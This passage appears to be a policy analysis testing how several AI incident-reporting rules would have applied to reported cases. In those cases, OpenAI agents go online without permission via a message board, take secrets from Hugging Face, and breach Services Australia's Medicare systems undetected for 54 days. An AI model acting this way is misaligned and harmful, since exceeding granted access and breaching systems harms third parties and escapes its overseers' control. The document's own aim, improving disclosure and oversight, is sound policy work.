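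The result changes if the deadlines run from late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. The public notice would have been due around June 2 and the first report on causes around July 10, a day before agents began taking secrets from Hugging Face. A notice that an unnamed test had gone wrong would not have told Hugging Face how to defend itself. But OpenAI would have had to investigate the message board in June, when it could still have prevented the attack.

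The confidential rule could have done the same, since the Commerce Department would also have received a report around June 2. A capable regulator would then have had more than five weeks to ask questions. But under either rule, the employees who considered the message board harmless would have had to realize they needed to report it. "An agent reached the internet without permission" would be a better trigger than "a serious safety incident," because employees would not have to judge how dangerous the incident was.

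OpenAI might still have published its voluntary accounts under the confidential rule, since it could hardly have hidden its involvement. But its lawyers could have advised it to put the detailed causes only in the confidential report, which plaintiffs could not use.

The rules differ most in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so the staged rule would have required it to warn Services Australia by August 15, which is 26 days earlier than it did. The agency confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email. At the same pace, it would have confirmed the flaw around August 20, and the public notice could have followed once the agency fixed it.

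Under the confidential rule, OpenAI would have reported to Washington by August 19, but Moran's bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia. The bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with other US agencies but has no similar provision for foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the US and its allies share selected information about such incidents, and note that the EU AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with other countries. Even so, a duty to warn the victim directly would get the warning there faster than passing it through two governments.

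None of the three rules would have shortened the 54 days between the Medicare breach and its discovery. Earlier discovery would have required OpenAI to search its agents' records sooner, or Services Australia to have a way to notice the intruder and trace it to OpenAI.
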